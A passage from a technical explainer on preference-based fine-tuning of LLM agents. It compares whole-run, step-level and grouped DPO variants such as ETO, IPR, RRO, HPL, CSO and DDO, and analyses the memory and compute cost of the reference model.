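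*Building Coding Agents* adds a term to both the KTO and DPO losses to preserve variety. With this term, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified using KTO and 49.8% using DPO. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did slightly better with DPO, at 10.5% against 10.1%. KTO also needed less memory because it processes one run at a time instead of two.

*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) used a teacher's corrections on ALFWorld and reports success rates of 88.1% for KTO, 71.6% for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and 91.0% for SFT. KTO's lead over DPO appears much larger here, but the experiment set $\lambda_-$ to zero, so KTO learned only from the good examples and was effectively another form of weighted imitation.

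## Comparing whole runs, segments or single steps

A final score shows that a run failed, but not which action made it fail. Finding that action is called credit assignment, and DPO on whole runs leaves it unsolved. Several methods therefore compare shorter pieces, such as two possible next actions at the same point in a task. These pairs are more precise, but most environments give no score for a single action, so the developer needs another way to decide which action is better.

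### One wrong step in ten

Suppose the agent takes ten steps to buy the sneakers and makes one mistake, clicking on the wrong colour at step seven. The run loses to a perfect purchase. Suppose also that $\beta = 0.1$, that the winner's log-ratio stays at zero, and that training continues until the margin is 1.0. The loser's log-ratio must then have fallen to −10, which can happen in many ways. Here are two:

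| How the loser's log-ratio falls | Step seven | Each of the other nine steps | Whole run | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mistake becomes less likely | −10 | 0 | −10 | 1.0 |
| Every step becomes less likely | −1 | −1 | −10 | 1.0 |

Suppose a rejected run contains nine sensible steps and one wrong click, and training lowers the run's total log-probability by 10 nats. If the whole drop falls on the wrong click, that click becomes about 22,000 times less likely and the agent's other behaviour is unchanged. If the drop is spread evenly over the ten steps, the wrong click becomes only 2.7 times less likely, while the probability of repeating the nine sensible steps falls by a factor of about 8,100. The loss is the same in both cases. The gradient pushes down the log-probability of all ten steps with equal weight, so training on a single pair tends to produce something like the second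 case.

Comparing whole runs penalises sensible steps in the losing run, but other pairs can correct this. Sensible search queries appear in both winning and losing runs, so over many pairs the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel, whereas wrong clicks appear mostly in losing runs. This correction works less well in ETO, where most winners are expert runs and the agent's own wording of a sensible step appears almost only in losing runs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO in effect assumes the agent goes wrong from its first action.

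With a step pair, the developer applies the same DPO loss to two actions that follow the same history $h$, rather than to two whole runs. The loss doesn't score the steps before or after the choice, so a pair at step seven doesn't train the model on the nine good steps. If the label is wrong, however, the pair's entire update favours the worse action.

### Why step pairs failed in ETO

Song and colleagues tried step pairs on WebShop. They replayed an expert run up to some step, let the agent choose the next action and finish the task, and compared its final reward with the expert's. If the agent's reward was lower, the expert's action at that step became the winner and the agent's became the loser. They also tried mixing step pairs with whole-run pairs.

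| Training of Llama-2-7B | Learning rate | β | Average reward on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole-run pairs | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Step pairs | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Step pairs, gentler settings | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Mixture | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 64.3 |

The score of 8.3 is below the untuned model's 17.9, so this training weakened skills the model already had. Song and colleagues suggest that poor estimates of action quality were the cause. Each label depended on how the agent finished the task, including any mistakes it made later. After SFT, the agent made a perfect purchase in only 33% of test tasks, so it could easily choose an action as good as the expert's and still receive a lower reward.

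One continuation per action is also a noisy way to compare two actions, even when the agent runs to the end of the task after both. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%. With one continuation each, 31% of the pairs that don't tie rank the worse action higher. With five continuations each, the figure is 21%.

The training settings probably contributed too. An action is much shorter than a run, so reaching the same margin requires a larger change per token. If a run has five actions of 40 tokens, a margin of 1.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ requires each token's log-probability to change by 0.025 on average for a whole-run pair, but by 0.125 for a step pair. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 lowers the step-pair figure to 0.025. This may partly explain why the gentler settings prevented the collapse, although they still left the model slightly worse than SFT.

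### Pairs from search trees

Some datasets already contain several attempts from the same point. In ToolBench, the predecessor of StableToolBench, ChatGPT answers requests by calling online services. When it gets stuck, it returns to an earlier point and tries a different call, which produces a tree with a successful path and several abandoned branches. Earlier work used only the successful paths for SFT.

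Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, use the abandoned branches as rejected examples. Wherever the successful path forks, they pair the call on that path with each alternative call from the same point. For example, if ChatGPT tried three calls at the start and only the third led to an answer, the third is preferred to each of the other two. This gave 69,393 pairs from about 42,000 trees, without any new calls to the services.

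Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with SFT and then with DPO on 8,202 of the preference pairs. The average pass rate rose from 0.53 after SFT to 0.65 after DPO, and the average number of steps fell from 32.1 to 22.6. However, a run counts as a pass on this measure if the model simply finishes with an answer and doesn't apologise. On a revised measure, where GPT-3.5 judges the answer, the pass rate rose from 0.29 to 0.36 with one version of GPT-3.5 and from 0.50 to 0.53 with another. They note that the DPO model tends to attempt partial answers rather than give up, and that the original measure counts these answers as passes.

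Chen and colleagues considered pairing whole successful paths with whole failed ones, but argued that this would generalise worse and would not suit a model that chooses one call at a time. They didn't test it, so their results show that step pairs can improve on SFT but not that they are better than whole-run pairs. The labels can also be wrong, because ChatGPT may have abandoned a branch after a later mistake even though its first call was sensible. With about four times as much SFT data and five times as many pairs, the pass rate on the hardest group of tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.36.

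### Estimating the value of a step

If a developer can return the environment to an earlier state, it's possible to measure an action's quality more directly. The agent takes the action, finishes the task $m$ times, and the developer averages the final rewards $R_j$:

$$\hat r(h, a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j$$

This takes a lot of compute because every candidate action needs $m$ continuations. IPR (iterative step-level process refinement), a 2024 method by Weimin Xiong and colleagues, estimates values this way along expert runs and uses those values to build step-level pairs.

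*RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), short for reward rising optimization, reduces the number of candidates by sampling next actions one at a time and stopping at the first whose estimated value is at least as high as the previous action's. Such an action always exists if the values are exact, because the previous action's value is the average value of the possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities, and at least one of them must be as high as the average. RRO then pairs the best candidate with the worst.

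If the first candidate meets the condition, it is both the best and the worst, so there is no useful pair. RRO therefore learns only from steps where the first candidate appeared to reduce the agent's chance of success. It averages fewer than two candidates per step, so it must skip a fair number of steps.

The table gives average rewards for Gemma-2-2B. InterCode-SQL is a benchmark in which the agent answers questions by querying a live database.

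| Method | WebShop reward | Candidates per step | InterCode-SQL reward | Candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.94 | – | 45.33 | – |
| ETO | 52.34 | – | 47.13 | – |
| IPR | 61.39 | 4 | 52.39 | 3 |
| Always five candidates | 61.20 | 5 | 54.68 | 5 |
| RRO | 62.91 | 1.86 | 55.08 | 1.64 |

All three step-level methods clearly outperform ETO on the same benchmark where ETO's own step pairs had failed. RRO's lead over always sampling five candidates is small, and Wang and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs. RRO's main advantage is that it needs only about a third as many candidates.

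### Groups of actions

Some actions are only useful together. To get an apple from the fridge, an agent has to go to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and opening the fridge is no use without the other steps. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces hierarchical preference learning (HPL), which adds pairs of short action sequences to whole-run and step-level pairs.

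They divide each expert run into groups of consecutive actions. From the start of each group, the agent produces its own sequence with the same number of actions, which becomes the loser. Matching the number of actions avoids the problem of losing runs that are much longer than winners. The agent then finishes the task five times from the end of each group to estimate its value. Gao and colleagues tested four ways of dividing the runs:

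- three groups of equal length;
- groups of three actions;
- a new group wherever the agent's uncertainty about its next action is in the top 20%;
- groups that GPT-4o identifies as subtasks.

HPL introduces the group pairs in order of difficulty, sorting them by length and by the gap in estimated value. Training starts with short groups that have a large gap, then adds somewhat longer groups and smaller gaps, and finally uses all the pairs. The total loss is the sum of an SFT loss and separate DPO losses for whole runs, steps and groups.

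The table gives average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL over three random seeds.

| Model | SFT | ETO | IPR | HPL, three equal groups | HPL, GPT-4o groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

HPL's lead over ETO and IPR is several times the variation between seeds. But HPL also combines more losses than either, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using groups. Removing the group loss hurt the 7-billion-parameter model more than removing the whole-run or step loss, which is better evidence of that effect. Removing the ordering by difficulty lowered the same model's average from 67.8 to 65.3.

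ETO and IPR score almost the same in this comparison, but IPR was nine points ahead on WebShop in the RRO experiments. The advantage of step-level pairs over whole-run pairs therefore varies a lot between set-ups.

Gao and colleagues also report the model calls and time needed to collect data on ALFWorld with the smaller model. ETO needed about 30,000 calls and just over an hour. IPR needed 750,000 calls and over six hours for its step-level data, while HPL needed around 200,000 calls and three and a half to four hours for its group pairs alone. The full HPL method also uses step-level pairs, so it needs more calls and time than IPR.

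### Testing whether another action rescues the run

IPR and HPL build pairs along expert runs. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, start from the agent's own failures and look for a step where a different action would have led to success. Their method, CSO, has four stages:

1. Collect runs in which the agent failed.
2. At each step, ask a stronger model for five alternative actions, and have a judge model score these and the agent's action from 0 to 1.
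3. Wherever the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65, take the alternative and let the agent finish the task from there.
4. If the agent now succeeds, pair the alternative as winner with the original action as loser.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both the stronger model and the judge. The agent itself finishes the task, so a pair is kept only if the agent can make use of the better action.

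The experiments tested an 8-billion-parameter research agent on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools, and on 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. "Step-DPO" in the table uses the same judge at every step but doesn't check whether the alternatives lead to success.

| Method | GAIA, % correct | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.9 | 23.0 |
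| Filtered imitation | 34.9 | 20.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-DPO | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

CSO's lead over IPR is about five questions on each benchmark, which is modest even though Li and colleagues average over three runs. Their tests of the separate stages are more informative:

| Version of CSO | Pairs | GAIA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and check by finishing the task | 671 | 49.5 |
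| Check only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

Training on 671 checked pairs worked better than training on six times as many unchecked ones. The judge mainly saves work, since dropping it made little difference to accuracy. Li and colleagues say that CSO trains on only 16% of the steps, but this appears to be the share of the judge's candidate pairs that passed the check (671 of 4,126), not of all steps in the runs.

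A successful check doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure. If the agent would succeed 20% of the time from that point whatever it did, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five alternatives would succeed. The pairs can still be useful, because a stronger model proposed each winner and the judge rated it well above the agent's choice. The source of the winners clearly mattered, since accuracy was only 42.7% when both actions in each pair came from the agent.

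The checking adds little computation. Li and colleagues estimate that, beyond the agent's own runs, CSO uses about 168 million tokens per round, compared with 141 million for Step-DPO and 212 million for ETO, which needs complete expert runs. In repeated rounds on the easiest GAIA questions, ETO improved at first but had fallen below SFT by the third round, while CSO reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there. Li and colleagues attribute ETO's decline to the way it lowers the probability of correct steps in failed runs.

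### Step pairs without an environment

All the methods that estimate or check a step's value need an environment that the agent can run again. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses only recorded expert runs. At each step, it gives the current model the expert's history and samples four possible next actions, without carrying them out. It discards any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's, such as a call to the same tool with the same arguments in a different order. The expert's action is the winner, and the remaining sample that is most likely under the model is the loser. The process repeats for five rounds, each time with new losers from the updated model.

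Discarding equivalent actions keeps DPO from teaching the model to prefer the expert's formatting. For the same reason, Chen and Yuille present each pair in several formats, with renamed tools or a different call syntax, always changing both actions in the same way. They also divide $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's length, so that long actions don't dominate, and continue to train on the expert's actions with an SFT loss.

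The method assumes that the expert's action is better than any different one, without evidence that the losing action would have failed, so it can penalise a good alternative route. It also trains only on situations that appear in expert runs, so the agent can't learn from it how to recover from mistakes the expert never made. On τ-bench, a training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning. Sampling more than four actions brought little benefit. The method still did better than ETO in Chen and Yuille's tests, so fairly crude labels can work if the pairs focus on mistakes the model is likely to make.

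### Branching from shared states

Two separately sampled runs of the same task usually share only their first few actions. Once they diverge, the agent is in different situations, so single actions can't be compared directly. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired successful and failed runs at the point where they first diverged, and found that 79.3% of these points were in the first fifth of the run. Such pairs teach the agent little about later decisions. Their labels are also doubtful, because many later actions could have determined the result.

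Ko and colleagues therefore create branches deliberately. They take a successful run and choose up to five points spread along it. At each point, they restore the environment and ask an expert model for up to three different actions. The expert finishes the task after each action, and the branch counts as a success or a failure. Of the resulting pairs, 56.4% come from the second half of the run.

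They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the agent and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the expert. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent finds and handles objects, and BabaIsAI is a puzzle game in which it can change the rules by moving words. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) is Ko and colleagues' own training objective.

| Training | BabyAI success | BabaIsAI success |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
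| DPO, separately sampled runs | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| DPO, branches | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| DDO, separately sampled runs | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| DDO, branches | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Branching raised DPO's success rate by 8 points on BabyAI and 16 on BabaIsAI. Much of this gain only made up for a loss, because DPO on separately sampled runs did worse than SFT. With branches, DPO beat SFT by only 2 and 4 points. Every pair compared single actions, so the experiment shows the benefit of choosing better points for comparison, but not whether comparing steps works better than comparing whole runs.

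Branching also found different solutions with fewer requests to the expert, averaging 28.6 per distinct successful run, compared with 65.3 when Ko and colleagues sampled complete runs separately.

#### The objective

There may be several good actions at the same point. For example, a shopper can refine the search or look at the next page of results. Ordinary DPO pairs each good action with a bad one but sets no target for dividing probability among the good ones, so training can end up strongly favouring one of them. DDO sets a target. Among the successful actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ after history $h$, the target probability of $a_j$ is

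$$q(a_j) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h)^\alpha}{\sum_k \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the successful actions keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, and with $\alpha = 0$ they all become equally likely. Ko and colleagues use 0.5. If the reference model makes one of two successful actions ten times as likely as the other, this value changes their shares from 91% and 9% to 76% and 24% in the target.

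For two successful actions $u$ and $v$, let $d$ be the log-ratio of $u$ minus that of $v$. The value of $d$ that would reach the target is

$$d^* = -(1-\alpha)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)}$$

DDO then replaces DPO's certain label with a probability, $p^* = \sigma(\beta d^*)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p^* \log \sigma(\beta d) - (1 - p^*) \log \sigma(-\beta d)$$

In the example, $d^*$ is −1.15, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the label is 0.47, so the loss treats the pair almost as a tie, slightly favouring the rarer action. The loss is lowest when $d = d^*$, which gives training an end point. When one action succeeds and the other fails, $p^*$ is 1 and the loss equals DPO's.

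#### Success and variety

In the main comparison, every preference method trained on the same branches. Coverage is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of runs, so a model scores well only if it succeeds and varies its approach. The two DivPO methods choose pairs that favour rarer good actions. The two tie-aware versions of DPO use the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models.

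| Method | BabyAI success | BabaIsAI success | WebShop success | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by frequency | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| DPO with ties, Rao–Kupper | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| DPO with ties, Davidson | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

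DPO made the agent slightly more successful but less varied than SFT, while DDO improved both success and variety. Allowing for ties didn't improve both, and it considerably reduced success on BabaIsAI. The WebShop results are less certain than the others because the success rates come from 50 shopping sessions, so DDO's lead over DPO is five purchases, and the coverage figures come from only three sessions with 20 runs each.

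Variety can help an agent recover when something goes wrong. Ko and colleagues took successful BabyAI runs, replaced one action with a different valid one, and let the same model continue. DDO recovered in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.1% for frequency-based DivPO and 69.7% for DPO.

SFT on the successful branches alone gave an average success rate of 0.64 on BabyAI and BabaIsAI, or 0.72 with about seven times as many training examples. DDO averaged 0.96 and the starting model 0.86, so this training made the agent worse. One possible reason is that the expert can still succeed after a poor action, and SFT then teaches the agent to copy that action. The failed branches therefore provide important information.

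A better alternative was to sample more randomly from the DPO model by raising its temperature. Going from 0.6 to 1.5 increased DPO's coverage from 0.31 to 0.39, close to DDO's 0.40. DPO's average success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, though DDO's was 0.76. A developer who mainly wants more variety could try this first, since it needs no extra training.

DDO also kept its advantage in several variations on BabyAI. With a 35-billion-parameter expert, its success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.87, still above SFT. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, it raised success from 0.85 to 0.91. When one model learned all four BabyAI tasks together, SFT scored 0.78, DPO 0.81 and DDO 0.92. The choice of $\alpha$ had a moderate effect, with success at 0.87 for $\alpha = 0$ and 0.90 for $\alpha = 1$. Changing $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference.

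### What each kind of pair requires

| Method | What it compares | How it decides which is better | Must restore earlier states | Help from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Whole runs | Final reward of each run | No | Complete runs |
| Search-tree pairs | Single calls | Which branch led to an answer | No, if the trees already exist | Complete search trees |
| RRO | Single actions | The agent finishes the task several times | Yes | Runs for the initial SFT |
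| HPL | Runs, steps and groups | The agent finishes the task several times | Yes | Complete runs |
| CSO | Single actions | The agent finishes the task after the new action | Yes | Alternative actions and a judge |
| Agentic-DPO | Single actions | Assumes the expert is right | No | Complete runs |
| DDO | Single actions | The expert finishes the task | Yes | Alternative actions and continuations |

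Restoring an earlier state is easy in a text game or a software container, but often impossible on a live website or after an agent has sent an email. Ko and colleagues also exclude random environments from their experiments. If the developer can restore the state, however, step pairs have an advantage in random environments, because both actions start after the same earlier events. Averaging several continuations reduces the effect of later luck, which whole-run DPO would attribute to the agent.

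The labels also depend on who finishes the task after the action being judged. An expert can rescue a run after an action that would have left the agent stuck, so DDO may label some actions as good even though the agent can't yet complete the task from there. CSO avoids this by letting the agent continue, but then a good action can look bad because the agent fails later. When a weak agent attempts a long task, few of its continuations will succeed, and an expert's continuations may be the only source of positive labels.

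The later successes are consistent with ETO's result, because ETO's step pairs combined unreliable labels with settings designed for whole runs. Removing the check from CSO is the closest test of the effect of unreliable labels. This lowered the GAIA score by 5.9 points, but the model still did better than after SFT. Poor labels alone therefore seem unlikely to explain ETO's fall from 63.1 to 8.3, and the learning rate and $\beta$ probably account for much of it. None of the later papers repeats ETO's experiment with better labels and the original settings, so the two causes remain hard to separate.

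## The reference model and what it costs

DPO needs log-probabilities from both the policy and a frozen reference model, while SFT and reward-weighted fine-tuning need only the policy's. The reference model takes up memory and adds about a third to the computation for each pair. Developers can avoid part of this overhead, and some newer losses don't use a reference model.

### What the reference does in the loss

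The margin can be rearranged to separate the two models:

$$\beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second difference doesn't change during training, so the reference contributes one fixed number per pair. If the reference gives run A a log-probability of −40 and run D one of −35, the difference is −5. Subtracting it makes every pair start at a margin of zero, whatever the initial probabilities of the two runs.

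This matters most when the runs differ in length. Suppose the winner has 200 tokens, the loser has 2,000, and the log-probability per token averages −0.2 in both. The totals are −40 and −400. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no reference, the margin would start at 36, the loss would be almost zero, and the model would learn almost nothing from the pair. If the long run were the winner, the margin would start at −36, and the pair would keep nearly its full weight until the policy had closed most of the 360 gap in log-probability.

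The common starting point also gives $\beta$ a consistent meaning. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair reaches a margin of 1.0 when the winner's log-probability has risen by 10 relative to the loser's. With $\beta = 0.5$, it needs a rise of only 2. At that margin, the pair has lost nearly half of its initial gradient weight, so a larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall after a smaller change in relative log-probability.

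The reference model affects only the weight on each pair's gradient, not its direction. No term in the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference.

### Why reward weighting needs no second model

In the lower bound that Mukherjee and colleagues derive for reward-weighted fine-tuning, the policy that produced the data, $\pi_0$, appears only in the constant:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\,(1 - \log \pi_0(y \mid x))\big]$$

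Training does not need to compute this constant. The training runs are sampled from the old policy, so they still keep the new policy close to it. Exponential weighting also draws runs from the reference instead of multiplying by the reference's probabilities.

When the training data serves as the anchor, its quality depends on the sample. With four runs per task, the model can memorise those four and lose other good solutions that $\pi_0$ would sometimes have produced. If the runs come from an expert, they anchor the model to the expert's behaviour instead of its own. DPO can use pairs from any source, so it needs explicit reference probabilities.

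### Choosing the reference

The reference model is usually the SFT checkpoint from which DPO starts. If the pairs came from another model that isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference on the winning outputs with SFT, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data. ETO similarly trains on expert runs, many of which later serve as winners.

An agent that has to write its actions in a strict format can fail completely without SFT. When Chen and Yuille removed the SFT stage from Agentic-DPO, accuracy on StableToolBench fell to 0% for both models they tested, because the software could no longer parse the agents' actions. The SFT checkpoint was both the starting policy and the reference, so this result doesn't show how much each role mattered.

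A different, stronger model can also serve as the reference, but then the margin no longer starts at zero. Suppose the policy initially favours the loser by 5 and a stronger reference favours the winner by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin starts at −1.0, and the policy has to shift by 20 to reach a margin of 1.0, compared with 10 if it were its own reference. The policy therefore has to shift further on pairs where the stronger model strongly favours the winner. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that stronger references could help, but only when they were compatible with the model being trained, probably through similar architecture or pre-training data. With the SFT model as the reference, a weaker constraint usually worked better, unless it was too weak.

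ETO instead replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each round. This resets every margin to zero and lets the model move further from the original. If each round reached its exact optimum, it would multiply every run's probability by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $K$ rounds would have the same effect as one round with $\beta/K$. For the sneaker runs with $\beta = 1$, the share of A would rise from 25% to 38% after one round, 52% after two and 63% after three. A developer who refreshes the reference may therefore need a larger $\beta$.

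*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a fixed reference as more stable but less adaptable, and reports that the multi-turn DPO of Xiong and colleagues, tested on maths agents, did better with a moving one. The reference can also move within a round. *DPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL training library, describes an option that by default mixes 60% of the current policy's weights into the reference every 512 steps. With these defaults, the reference would never move on a dataset of ETO's size, because three passes through 1,938 pairs at 16 pairs per step take only about 360 steps.

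### Memory and compute for an 8-billion-parameter model

A model's weights take two bytes per parameter in 16-bit precision, so a frozen 8-billion-parameter reference takes about 16 GB. Training all the policy's weights takes far more memory, because the usual Adam optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages of the gradients. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. The figures below assume a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of Llama-3-8B, which adds about 42 million parameters.

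| Memory, in GB | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | 16 | 16 |
| Gradients | 16 | under 0.1 |
| Optimiser state, with 32-bit weights | 96 | 0.5 |
| Adapter weights | – | under 0.1 |
| Separate copy of the reference | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 144 | about 33 |

The reference model increases memory use by an eighth in full training but nearly doubles it with LoRA. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the reference at 70 to 140 GB, which corresponds to 8-bit and 16-bit weights.

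A forward pass over one run counts as 1 unit of computation, and a backward pass counts as 2. The figures in the table apply when both runs are equally long.

| Training on one winner and one loser | Policy | Reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the winner only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning on both | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| DPO | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| DPO with stored reference scores | 6 | 0 | 6 |

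The reference model therefore accounts for a quarter of DPO's computation, and the rest of the difference from SFT comes from training on the losing run. Masking the observations saves almost no computation here, because the model still has to process them. For a pair of 10,000-token runs, DPO takes about 1.3 quadrillion operations, or 3 seconds on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion per second. A pass over 1,938 such pairs would take under two hours on that GPU.

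These estimates agree fairly well with measurements. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares DPO with a loss that has no reference model, using each to train Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs. Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20%, where the table predicts 25%, and peak memory by about 10%, where the memory estimate predicts 11%.

#### Two long runs at once

The gradient weight depends on both runs, so ordinary DPO code processes them together and keeps the intermediate values of both for the backward pass. To save memory, it's common to keep only one vector per token at each layer and recompute the rest. For Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that still takes about 2.6 GB for a 10,000-token run. The scores for every possible next token take another 5 GB in 32-bit precision, because the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries. A pair needs twice as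 much, roughly 15 GB, before counting any temporary copies. The reference model has no backward pass, so it adds little.

A developer who runs out of memory can compute the margin first, without storing anything for a backward pass. The weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is then a known number, and the policy can train on the winner with that weight and then on the loser with its negative. This gives the same gradient and halves the activation memory, but takes 10 units per pair instead of 8.

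How the software handles long runs also matters. By default, Hugging Face's trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, which for many agent runs would remove the steps where the winner and the loser differ. The DPO recipe from Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and training, skips a pair if either run is too long. Since failed runs are often the longest, this could remove many of the most common failures.

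#### Producing the losers

These figures exclude the resources used to run the agent. *HarnessX* (2026), which trains agents together with the software around them, identifies these runs as the most resource-intensive part of reinforcement learning for agents, ahead of the gradient updates.

For a developer who has only expert runs, obtaining losing runs is probably the largest piece of extra work in moving from SFT to DPO. A developer who already uses filtered imitation needs no extra runs, because that method produces failed runs and discards them. Reward-weighted fine-tuning needs the same runs as DPO does when DPO trains on the agent's own successes and failures.

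### Storing the reference scores

Since the reference model contributes a fixed number to each pair, a developer can compute that number once and remove the model from memory before training. Over three passes through the data, this reduces the total from 24 units per pair to 20. With a single pass, it saves memory but no computation. Storing scores by run instead of by pair saves more computation when runs appear in several pairs. The six pairs from the four sneaker runs then need four forward passes through the reference model, instead of the twelve needed to score each pair separately.

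If the reference model produced the runs, even this extra pass may be unnecessary. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) records the probability of each action when its web agent generates it, and later uses those values as the reference. This works only if the software that runs the agent computes the same probabilities as the training software. Winning runs from experts still need a forward pass, because the reference model didn't generate them.

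The same reference model must also score both runs in a pair, or $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't cancel. *HarnessX* scores each run under whichever version of the model produced it and stores the result on disk. That suits its online reinforcement learning method, which compares the current policy with the one that generated each run. A developer couldn't use those scores directly for a DPO pair whose runs came from different versions.

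Stored scores become invalid whenever the reference model or the text changes. Fireworks AI advises recomputing them after any change to the starting model, and keeping the tokenizer and formatting the same. Hugging Face's trainer doesn't support stored scores with streamed data, with a reference model that changes during training, or with Liger Kernel, a package that reduces memory use. Agentic-DPO would need several scores per pair, because it picks one of four formats at random each time a pair appears.

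### Switching off an adapter

LoRA can also save memory. The original weights stay frozen, so switching off the adapter recovers the starting model. The same 16 GB of weights can serve as both policy and reference, which reduces the LoRA total from about 33 GB to 17 GB. The reference still needs its forward passes, so the computation remains at 8 units per pair unless the developer also stores the scores.

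Full training changes the original weights, so they can't also serve as the reference. Fireworks AI therefore uses a separate reference for full training and a shared one for LoRA.

It can also go wrong when the SFT stage used LoRA as well. Switching off the only adapter would then give the model from before SFT, which is the wrong reference. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists three solutions:

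- Load two complete models, which works but wastes memory.
- Merge the SFT adapter into the original weights and train a new adapter on top, so that switching off the new one gives the SFT model.
- Load the SFT adapter twice, train one copy and keep the other frozen as the reference, at the cost of one extra adapter.

If the original weights are in 4-bit precision, the developer has to convert them to a higher precision before merging, and then either compress the result again or accept the higher memory use. Loading the adapter twice avoids this, and a second copy of the rank-16 adapter above takes less than 0.1 GB.

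### Measured cost per step

Chen and Yuille timed training on τ-bench with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. An Agentic-DPO step took as long as 1.6 SFT steps, and an online GRPO step took as long as 13.6. The Agentic-DPO ratio is lower than the 2.7 that the unit count gives for DPO relative to SFT. Fixed work in every step, such as updating the weights, may explain part of the difference. The pairs compare single actions, so the result may not hold for pairs of whole runs.

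Total compute also depends on the number of training steps. If GRPO needed 100 steps and Agentic-DPO needed 1,000, GRPO would use less compute overall, at 1,360 units against 1,600. The number of steps can depend on the model. On StableToolBench, the 9-billion-parameter model reached its best result after one round of new losers, while the 2-billion-parameter model needed several.

The 1.6 figure also leaves out the expert runs and the SFT stage before Agentic-DPO. Chen and Yuille attribute it to the passes over the expert's action and the losing one, so it probably doesn't include sampling four candidate actions at each expert step. The large gap between 1.6 and GRPO's 13.6 is still informative, because GRPO has to produce complete new runs for every training step.

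### SimPO and ORPO

Some losses avoid the reference altogether. Contrastive preference learning does this by using plain log-probabilities, but then length becomes a problem again. Meng and colleagues' SimPO solves it by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

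Here $\gamma$ is a target margin, unrelated to the discount factor in DMPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5 and a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. This $\beta$ is much higher than in DPO because per-token averages are small.

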